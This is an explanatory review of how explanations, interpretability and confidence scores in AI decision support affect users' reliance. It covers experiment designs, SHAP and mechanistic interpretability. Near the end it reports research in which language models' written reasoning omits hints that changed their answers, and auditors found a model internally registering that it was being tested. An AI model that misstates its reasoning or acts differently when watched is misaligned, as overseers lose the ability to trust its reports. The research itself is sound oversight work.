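# Explainability, interpretability and stated uncertainty in AI decision support, and their effects on users' trust

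## AI decision support and how its use is studied

AI decision support is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. A radiologist may get a flag on a scan, or a loan officer an estimate of the chance that an applicant will default. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in the field, contrasts this arrangement with full automation, which is often undesirable in medicine and criminal justice because of safety, ethical and legal concerns.

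Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can sometimes tell good advice from bad. Developers have tried to make this easier by showing how the system works, giving reasons for its advice, and showing how likely the advice is to be right. Much of the research on decision support is about whether any of these methods work.

In American health care, users' ability to judge a recommendation independently also affects how software is regulated. *Decision Support Interventions*, from ONC, the federal office that oversees the certification of health-record software, defines predictive decision support broadly, as technology that derives relationships from training data and outputs a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis in support of a decision. Congress exempted some of these tools from regulation as medical devices in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision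 Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one criterion is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. A tool that showed only its conclusion would be unlikely to meet this criterion.

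### What the user gets, and what the user may ask

Many decision-support systems are classifiers, which sort each case into one of a fixed set of categories. The model computes a probability for every category. The system shows the most likely category as its prediction and may show that category's probability as a confidence score. With only two categories, the score cannot fall below 50%. For example, a model that gives "admit" a 40% probability gives "send home" 60%, so it recommends sending the patient home. Some systems replace the number with a label such as "high" or "low". Systems that predict a quantity, such as a house price, need a different format, usually a range of plausible values.

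A user who doubts a piece of advice may ask how the system works, why it gave that advice, and how sure it is. These questions have a long history in interface design. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) lists questions that users might ask an AI system, with separate entries for the system's overall logic and the reasons behind a single prediction. It builds partly on an earlier list by Lim and Dey, who had studied devices that adapt to their surroundings and who gave certainty its own heading.

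Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works. For example, a model that advises a hospital on whether to admit a patient might add up points for age, blood pressure and oxygen level, and advise admission above a certain total. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a particular output, such as by showing that one patient's low oxygen level tipped the total. The system can also state how sure it is as a probability, such as 60%. Lai and colleagues classify reasons and confidence together as information about a prediction, separate from information about the model. Reasons give the physician medical facts to check, which a probability does not, but they don't tell her how often advice of this kind turns out wrong.

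### An invented example: 100 patients

Suppose the hospital aid recommends "admit" or "send home" for each of 100 patients, and the hospital later learns which choice was right.

| Confidence shown | Patients | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The aid's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the advice is right: the advice is right for 54 of the 60 patients marked 90%, and for 24 of the 40 marked 60%. The score carries some information about where the errors lie, since 16 of the 22 errors are among the patients marked 60%. But a physician treating one patient cannot tell from the score whether the advice is wrong, because six errors are among the patients marked 90% and most of the advice marked 60% is right.

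### The usual experiment

To study how people respond to AI advice, researchers mostly use the judge-advisor system, a design from older work on human advisers. The participant, as the judge, answers alone, sees advice from the AI, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice at the right times, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer version of it.

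In each trial of Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, the participant reads a short profile of a real but anonymous person (age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and a few other facts) and predicts whether that person earned more or less than $50,000 a year. The participant also rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. The next screen shows the AI's prediction with a brief explanation, and the participant has to select the features that the explanation highlighted, which guards against clicking through without reading. The participant then makes a final prediction and rates their confidence again. Each participant completes 50 trials.

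The details vary between studies. Participants in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) worked through personal-finance scenarios with four or five options each, and were explicitly told that they could update their choice or keep it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave participants 20 practice trials before the 40 that counted, so that they could see the true answers and form an impression of the model. The researchers also paid five cents for each right final answer and deducted two for each wrong one. Without such a stake, a bored participant might accept all the advice just to finish.

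The income profiles come from US census data of the 1990s, and other popular tasks use similarly old public records. Researchers choose them because the true outcomes are on file, so they can score every answer. However, these tasks are far from real work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, largely crowd workers, and about half of the studies listed this as a limitation. A crowd worker guessing a stranger's income has much less training for judging the AI's advice than a physician does.

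The first answer is meant to record what the person would have decided without help, but giving it may also affect their thinking slightly. Lai and colleagues point out that answering first forces people to engage more deliberately with their own judgement, and many workplaces impose no such step. A few studies therefore show the advice alongside the case from the start. This is closer to how much software works, but researchers then have no initial answer against which to measure a change of mind.

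### Switching and agreement

When participants answer each case both before and after seeing the AI's advice, the simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. A stricter measure is switching, which Zhang and colleagues compute as the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the AI's answer.

Agreement with an aid mixes the influence of its advice with coincidence of opinion, whereas switching to its answer takes a deliberate act. Suppose that a physician working alone would be right on 70 of 100 patients and the aid on 78, and that their errors are independent. Then, to the nearest whole patient, both are right on 55, only she is right on 15, only the aid is right on 23, and neither is right on 7. They agree on the 62 patients where both are right or both are wrong. If she never looks at the advice, her final agreement is still 62%,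 which could be mistaken for moderate reliance. Her switching rate is zero, which accurately reflects that she didn't use the advice.

Disagreements are also the only cases in which advice can change the outcome, at least if people keep an answer that the AI has seconded. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) notes that a person whose view matches the advice has little to reconsider, while a person who meets a conflict must weigh the advice against their own assessment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's. Let *t* be the share of right advice that the person takes when their own answer was wrong, and *f* the share of wrong advice that they take when their own answer was right. For a two-way choice with independent errors,

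accuracy with advice = *h a* + *h* (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*) *a t*

The term *h a* covers the cases in which the person and the AI are both right, where the person's handling of advice makes no difference. It matters only in the other two terms, one for resisting wrong advice and one for taking right advice. Cases in which both are wrong add nothing, because with only two options they have picked the same wrong answer.

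As Raees and Papangelis stress, the switching rate does not measure whether users were right to switch. Suppose the physician switches on 19 of her 38 disagreements with the aid. If the aid was right in all 19 cases, she ends with 89 right decisions. If she instead gives up all 15 of the right answers she had among those disagreements and corrects only four wrong ones, she ends with 59. In both cases her switching rate is 50% and her final agreement with the aid is 81%. Researchers therefore often split the disagreements by who was right. Tsuchiya and Baba, for example, report separately how often participants switched to a right answer from the AI and how often they kept their own right answer against wrong advice. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

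### Comparing conditions

An experiment on explanations or confidence scores has to compare people who see them with people who don't, or the same people with and without them. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version. Zhang and colleagues varied whether participants saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the model had all the facts the participant had. They randomly assigned nine people to each of the eight combinations. Random assignment keeps the groups alike on average, but in groups of nine, a few unusually trusting people can still skew a comparison.

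In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version, so fewer people are needed because each person's responses can be compared with their own. The drawback is carry-over between cases: someone who sees the AI make a mistake on the second case may still distrust it on the tenth, whichever version they see then. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues used this design with 20 logic puzzles in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They kept wrong advice and misleading confidence out of the first three puzzles to avoid putting participants off the AI at the start. A study can also combine within-subjects and between-subjects comparisons. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, each participant had one, three or five AI advisers throughout, which is a between-subjects comparison. For participants with several advisers, how much the advisers agreed varied from case to case, which is a within-subjects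 comparison.

### Why the AI is often a script

Researchers can observe over-reliance only when the AI is wrong, which is rare with an accurate system. A participant who sees 20 cases from a model with 95% accuracy will meet one error on average, at a point the researchers did not choose. Many researchers therefore write the advice themselves and present it as the output of an AI system, in what they call a Wizard of Oz study. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used simulated systems.

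Fregosi and colleagues scripted their AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, saying this gave them more control over the interaction. Scripting also let them choose which advice came with high or low confidence, and they made the confidence misleading on seven puzzles. Every participant saw the same errors on the same puzzles, so chance differences in the AI's errors could not explain differences in behaviour.

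Lai and colleagues warn that real models behave in complex ways that are hard to script, and that a poor imitation weakens a study's conclusions. The scripted error rate also matters, because people who receive wrong advice half the time may become warier than they would with the hospital aid, which is right on 78 patients in 100. Some studies compromise by using a real model but controlling the cases. Tsuchiya and Baba trained small decision-tree models and kept only those that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from each band of model confidence, so participants saw low-confidence predictions more often than they would have in a random sample.

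### Why more trust is not the aim

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis distinguish the two because a person may have to rely on a system that they do not much trust. Companies that sell decision support have an interest in raising both, since distrust slows adoption.

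More trust does not always lead to better decisions. If the physician trusted the hospital aid completely, she would follow it on all 100 patients and make 78 right decisions and 22 wrong ones. That is still better than the 70 right decisions she makes alone, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that she can tell good advice from bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat calibrating trust, which means matching it to what the system can do, as a separate goal from enhancing it. A display would enhance the physician's trust if it made her more willing to accept every recommendation, but it would calibrate her trust only if it made her more willing to follow the aid when it is right than when it is wrong.

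## Interpretability, or understanding how a model works

Interpretability, or understanding how a model works, has no settled definition. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it explainability, and many researchers have used the word "interpretability" without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that the reasons and descriptions researchers gave when calling their models interpretable differed too much for them all to have meant the same thing. He separated after-the-fact explanations of an output from "transparency", an understanding of the mechanism itself, which can cover the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

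### Lipton's three levels

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can simulate a model if they can use the input data and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human cognition restrict how much people can disagree about it.

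*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model has a meaning that someone can put into words. For example, a decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and one of its branches might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model whose inputs are anonymous codes is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns how a model is trained. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with data nobody has seen yet. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, offers no such guarantee. Its methods work, but Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood how, or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. He added that humans are not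 transparent at any of these levels.

### A points score worked by hand

Suppose that the hospital aid from the earlier example is a points score with three items.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 65 or over | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 | 1 |
| Blood oxygen below 92% | 2 |

A second table turns the total into advice.

| Total | Chance that the patient needs admission | Advice | Confidence shown |
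|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Send home | 90% |
| 1 | 40% | Send home | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | Admit | 60% |
| 3 or 4 | 90% | Admit | 90% |

A 71-year-old woman with a systolic pressure of 118 and blood oxygen of 90% gets one point for age, none for blood pressure and two for oxygen. The physician simulates the model by adding these points and finding that a total of 3 gives the advice to admit her, with 90% confidence.

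She can also apply the aid to a hypothetical patient. If the oxygen reading were 93%, the total would be 1 and the advice would change to "send home", with 60% confidence. The advice therefore depends on the oxygen reading, so a physician who suspects that the sensor has slipped knows to measure again. Three yes-or-no findings have only eight possible combinations, and the aid would recommend admission for five of them, so she could write out its advice for every combination.

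These points and percentages are invented, but the format is common. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that physicians have devised hundreds of such scores by hand. An algorithm can also produce them from data. One of her examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Its five items include one point for two or more prior arrests and minus one for being 40 or older at release. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

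### Constraints on a model's form

According to Rudin, an interpretable model is usually one its builders have "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject. A common constraint is sparsity, which limits the model to a few terms because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Another is monotonicity, which allows the output to move only one way as an input rises. In the triage aid, a monotonicity constraint would guarantee that a worse oxygen reading never lowers the score.

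In an additive model, each input makes a separate contribution to the total, which need not follow a straight line. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes generalised additive models, which replace each weight of a linear model with a curve. Such a model could predict danger at both very low and very high body temperatures, and a reader could still plot the temperature curve and inspect it on its own.

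To impose sparsity, a developer can charge the model for its size. In Rudin's formulation, training looks for the model *f* that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × size of *f*

where size might be the number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. An algorithm of this type produced a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but the software solved this one in under a minute.

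This definition covers some models that fail Lipton's strictest test. For example, a developer could force a model with thousands of terms to be monotonic in every input, which would give users a guarantee about its behaviour even though they couldn't follow its arithmetic. Rudin accepts this. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and thinks no single definition can serve every field. Her paper is best known for its argument that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached.

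### Hard cases

Lipton argues that a model's type does not by itself determine whether it is interpretable, although people often call linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks opaque. In a linear model with 5,000 inputs, each step is an easy multiplication and addition, but at ten seconds a step, a person would need about 14 hours to work through one prediction. The model may still be decomposable if all 5,000 inputs mean something. In image recognition, a linear model isn't decomposable either, because its inputs are pixels and, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out, a person can learn nothing about a picture from a single pixel.

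A deep decision tree is harder to classify. A full tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to review. But a prediction for one patient uses only 20 questions, which a nurse could answer in a few minutes. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore need two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed for a single prediction. A small neural network with three inputs, two intermediate units and one output has only 11 parameters, so anyone with a calculator can run it. But what the two intermediate units represent may be unclear, so the network could be simulatable without being decomposable.

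A simple formula can also be secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box to judges because its owner keeps it confidential. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. Interpretability therefore depends on who has access to the model, since the company's staff can understand COMPAS but the defendant cannot. Secrecy also hides what a score leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

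Even if COMPAS were published, it would not be easy to calculate by hand, because it needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. At the same rate, about 3% of forms for the three-item triage score would contain an error, and the physician could recheck all three entries at the bedside.

A weight that changes sign is the most awkward case for decomposability. Lipton observes that the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how.

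| Caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

In one example, vaccination halves the rate of flu among both high-risk and low-risk people, but high-risk people get vaccinated more often, so the vaccinated have slightly more flu overall. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of plus 1.2 percentage points. Adding an input for high risk changes that weight to minus 6 points. A reader can easily work out what either model will predict, but would be wrong to conclude from the first weight that vaccines cause flu. Mumuni and Mumuni explain that reading a weight as one input's contribution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, which they almost never are in practice. A reader can therefore understand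 how a model works and still misunderstand the part of the world it predicts.

### The pneumonia model

That gap can be dangerous, and people have a chance to notice it if they can see how the model works. Lipton retells a case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This was accurate, but asthma patients in the data died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model for triage, it would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that was lowering their risk.

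Ordinary testing would probably have missed this. Developers usually test a model on records held back from the same data, and those records would show the same low death rate among asthma patients. A confidence score would not have helped either, since it could match the death rates in the records exactly.

A points score would make the problem easy to see. Suppose the triage aid had a fourth line, "Asthma: −1". A 71-year-old with low blood pressure scores 2, and the aid recommends admission. If she also had asthma, her total would drop to 1 and the aid would recommend sending her home. Any physician would know enough medicine to question the minus sign, but working out where it came from also requires knowledge of the hospital. Deleting the line might not fully fix the problem, because another input, such as an inhaler prescription, could carry much of the same information.

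With other kinds of input, there may be no suspicious line to find. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and not anything about the patient's anatomy. The network's inputs were pixels, so none of its weights had a label like "asthma".

### Reverse-engineering neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand how such a network, once trained, computes its outputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, quotes a 2021 passage in which Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Other methods measure how much each input influenced an output, or look for high-level concepts that a network represents. According to the review *Mechanistic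 Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the mechanistic approach differs in aiming to find the precise chain of causes from input to output.

A large language model involves far more calculation than a points score. Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, has about 32 billion parameters. A person doing one multiplication a second would need roughly a thousand years to produce a single word or word fragment. Nobody really knows how large language models work internally, as the AI company Anthropic acknowledges at the top of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of its interpretability research.

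Researchers have therefore aimed at something closer to decomposability. A network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, in response to an input. A natural first step was to find out what each neuron responds to, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

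The output of these tools can be overwhelming. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. In one example, a model asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 wrongly answered 95. The strongest features at individual words concerned digits and arithmetic. When the researchers averaged the activations over the whole reply before extracting features, the strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an investigator would want to know.

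Two leading teams have moved away from the goal of a complete account of how a model works. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. Anthropic's team had long tried to break networks into understandable components and describe how these interact, but complete accounts have proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier than giving a complete account. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this,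 though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One of these translators is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a written description and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere. However, the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers checked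 their case studies with independent methods.

Such checks matter because a plausible description is weak evidence on its own. In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis ran so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders, and even methods that test causes, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random parameters, which have no learned mechanism to explain. They want researchers to treat each finding as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against explicit alternatives.

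Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately), and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as a single job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023, with older tools and models, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

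This view has some practical support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons selected to detect harmful text generally did so better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in modified models. These tests used models with public weights, and testingthewaters notes that outsiders cannot tell whether such techniques carry over to the leading companies' unpublished designs. Even if Cammarata is right, naming each neuron's job would make a network largely decomposable but leave the problem of following how millions of neurons combine to produce one answer.

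### Engineers' understanding and users' understanding

Sparse autoencoders and activation translators are tools for people who build and audit models. A physician seeing a patient has neither the access nor the time to use them. Algorithmic transparency also mainly interests those who retrain the model.

She can still benefit from what the engineers learn. If they find that a model underrates the risk to asthma patients, they can repair it or warn the hospital, and she only needs to understand the warning. But she has to take their word for it rather than check the advice herself, so their understanding would not give her the independent review that the FDA looks for. Engineers can also miss problems that users would catch. Someone with no medical training might see nothing strange in a minus sign beside asthma.

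Even a physician who fully understands the triage score can't tell by recalculating it which of the recommendations marked 60% are wrong. Two patients with the same three findings get the same total, though one may need a bed and the other may not. Understanding the score does tell her which facts it includes. If the patient is confused or has nobody at home to call for help, she knows that the total doesn't reflect this and that she must weigh it herself. Whether people given a transparent model actually use it this way is a question for experiments.

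## Explainability, or giving reasons for a particular output

Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a particular output, which people can sometimes do without understanding the mechanism. A physician who adds up the points for the 71-year-old with low oxygen already knows why the total is 3. If the hospital replaced the points score with a neural network, nobody could follow the calculation. The network's developers could still add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterward by a separate method or by the model itself.

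A local explanation covers one output, such as the advice to admit a particular patient, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Rudin's example of a global explanation is that, in a lending model, people who are behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. Neither kind can safely replace the other, because blood pressure, for example, might have little influence across a hospital's patients and still change the advice for one of them. People who use decision support handle one case at a time, so they mostly see local explanations, while global ones are more useful to those who choose or audit the system.

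### The main kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Two popular tools are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as simple models fitted to predict what a complex model does for inputs close to one case. LIME, for instance, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results.

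A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "with a lower pulse, the advice would have been to send the patient home". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of language models on clinical questions, notes that an explanation may not help a clinician if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit. If several changes would each be enough, the software has to pick one to show. A counterfactual also leaves out any finding that supported the advice but could not have reversed it alone.

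Software can also show *similar past cases*, such as the five patients in the hospital's records who most resemble the current one, and what happened to each. Physicians are used to reasoning from cases, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. If the software matches patients on age and sex while the model relies mostly on oxygen, those five cases explain little about why the model gave its advice. Some models predict by comparing a case with stored examples, so displaying those examples shows part of how the model reached its prediction.

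A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. On a chest scan, for example, it might put a bright patch over one lung. Heat maps are a form of attribution in which the inputs are pixels.

Language models can write out their reasons in prose, either before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, or afterwards, to justify the answer. Most people find prose the easiest format to read, but it is hard to check because it can include anything, even medical facts that had no bearing on the answer.

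### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the members, and the winnings are the gap between this prediction and the average one. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

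The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in *S* are fixed at this case's values and the rest vary as they do among patients generally. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in that average when input *i* is fixed too. The factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1) weight these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could be fixed.

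Suppose an invented model predicts the chance that a patient needs admission from two inputs, and that 100 past patients fall into four groups.

| | Oxygen 92% or above | Oxygen below 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 10% (40 patients) | 50% (10 patients) |
| 65 or over | 20% (40 patients) | 90% (10 patients) |

For the 71-year-old with an oxygen reading of 90%, the model predicts 90%. The calculation needs four averages.

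| What is known about her | Calculation | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 | 26% |
| Age only | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 | 34% |
| Oxygen only | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 | 70% |
| Age and oxygen | 90 | 90% |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each movement has a weight of one half:

age: ½ (34 − 26) + ½ (90 − 70) = 4 + 10 = 14 points

oxygen: ½ (70 − 26) + ½ (90 − 34) = 22 + 28 = 50 points

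The contributions add up to 64 points, the difference between her prediction of 90% and the average of 26%. Contributions always add up to this difference, because in every order the movements start at the average prediction and end at the prediction for the case.

If she were under 65, the prediction would fall by 40 points, to the 50% in the first table for a younger patient with low oxygen, rather than by the 14 points listed for age. Age matters far more in this model when oxygen is low, and a single number per input cannot show that. Calculating the contributions exactly can also take a lot of computation. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the contributions from a sample.

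Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Suppose another model uses only oxygen, predicting 90% when it is low and 10% otherwise. Half the patients are 65 or over, and low oxygen occurs in 30% of them but only 10% of younger patients. The average prediction is again 26%. The software has to decide how to fill in her oxygen reading while it is still "unknown". If it draws on patients in her age group, the average prediction rises to 34% once her age is known, and age gets ½ (34 − 26) + ½ (90 − 90) = 4 points, although the model doesn't use age. If it draws on all patients, age gets zero. The points add up correctly either way, so a correct sum doesn't show whether the model used an input.

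### Fidelity, and how an accurate imitation can mislead

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Her argument applies best to explanations that stand in for an entire model. A counterfactual covers only a specific change to the input, such as a lower pulse, and anyone with access to the model can check it by making that change and running the model again.

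An explanatory model can closely match another model's predictions and still misrepresent how they were made. Rudin considers a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both inputs are correlated with race in the data, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that gives being black as the reason for a prediction. A judge who read that explanation would wrongly think the original model had used race.

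Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, the confidential score used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after age and criminal history were taken into account. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could depend on race where COMPAS itself only uses age in a complicated way. COMPAS might still depend on race, but outsiders cannot inspect it to find out. A court may also have good reason to care that scores differ by race, whatever the formula, but that difference is a pattern in the outputs. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

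Heat maps can leave out too much. Rudin reproduces an example in which an image classifier is given a photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each may correctly mark the pixels that mattered, but neither shows what the network did with them. Rudin notes that such maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whatever the label. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers see a bright patch on the dog's face and conclude that the network has recognised a dog, though they might have seen the same patch if it had answered "flute".

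An explanation can convince a reader without matching how the model produced its output, because how convincing it is depends on the reader. A vague heat map can persuade people because they fill in the missing reasoning themselves. Language models write out that reasoning in fluent sentences, so the difference between a convincing explanation and an accurate one matters even more with these models.

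### Do language models' stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Researchers who study language models usually call fidelity "faithfulness". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that a model's written reasoning often appears only weakly connected to the process that produces its answer. One study it cites, *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), tested this connection in four small language models. The researchers had each model reason through multiple-choice questions. They then altered the model's parameters to erase the content of one reasoning step and asked for the answer again, this time without written reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had probably relied on that step's content.

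Erasing at least one step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Tutek and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since a model may be able to reach the same answer in several ways. They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of erasing the step, so they were a poor guide to which steps the model depended on.

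#### Planted hints

A more common test, which dates from 2023, plants a hint in the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of the reasons should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation.

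These rates depend on the method of judging. Young used another language model to decide whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint, and a different automated method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. In a cruder keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the final answer text. For one model the figures were 93% and zero. This gap matters for decision support because a busy user may read only the final answer.

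Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete but still faithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a network. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that at least 80% of explanations from three small models did not mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint. Drawing more samples also made the models more likely to mention the professor hint at least once. Over 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of doing so, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or data tags.

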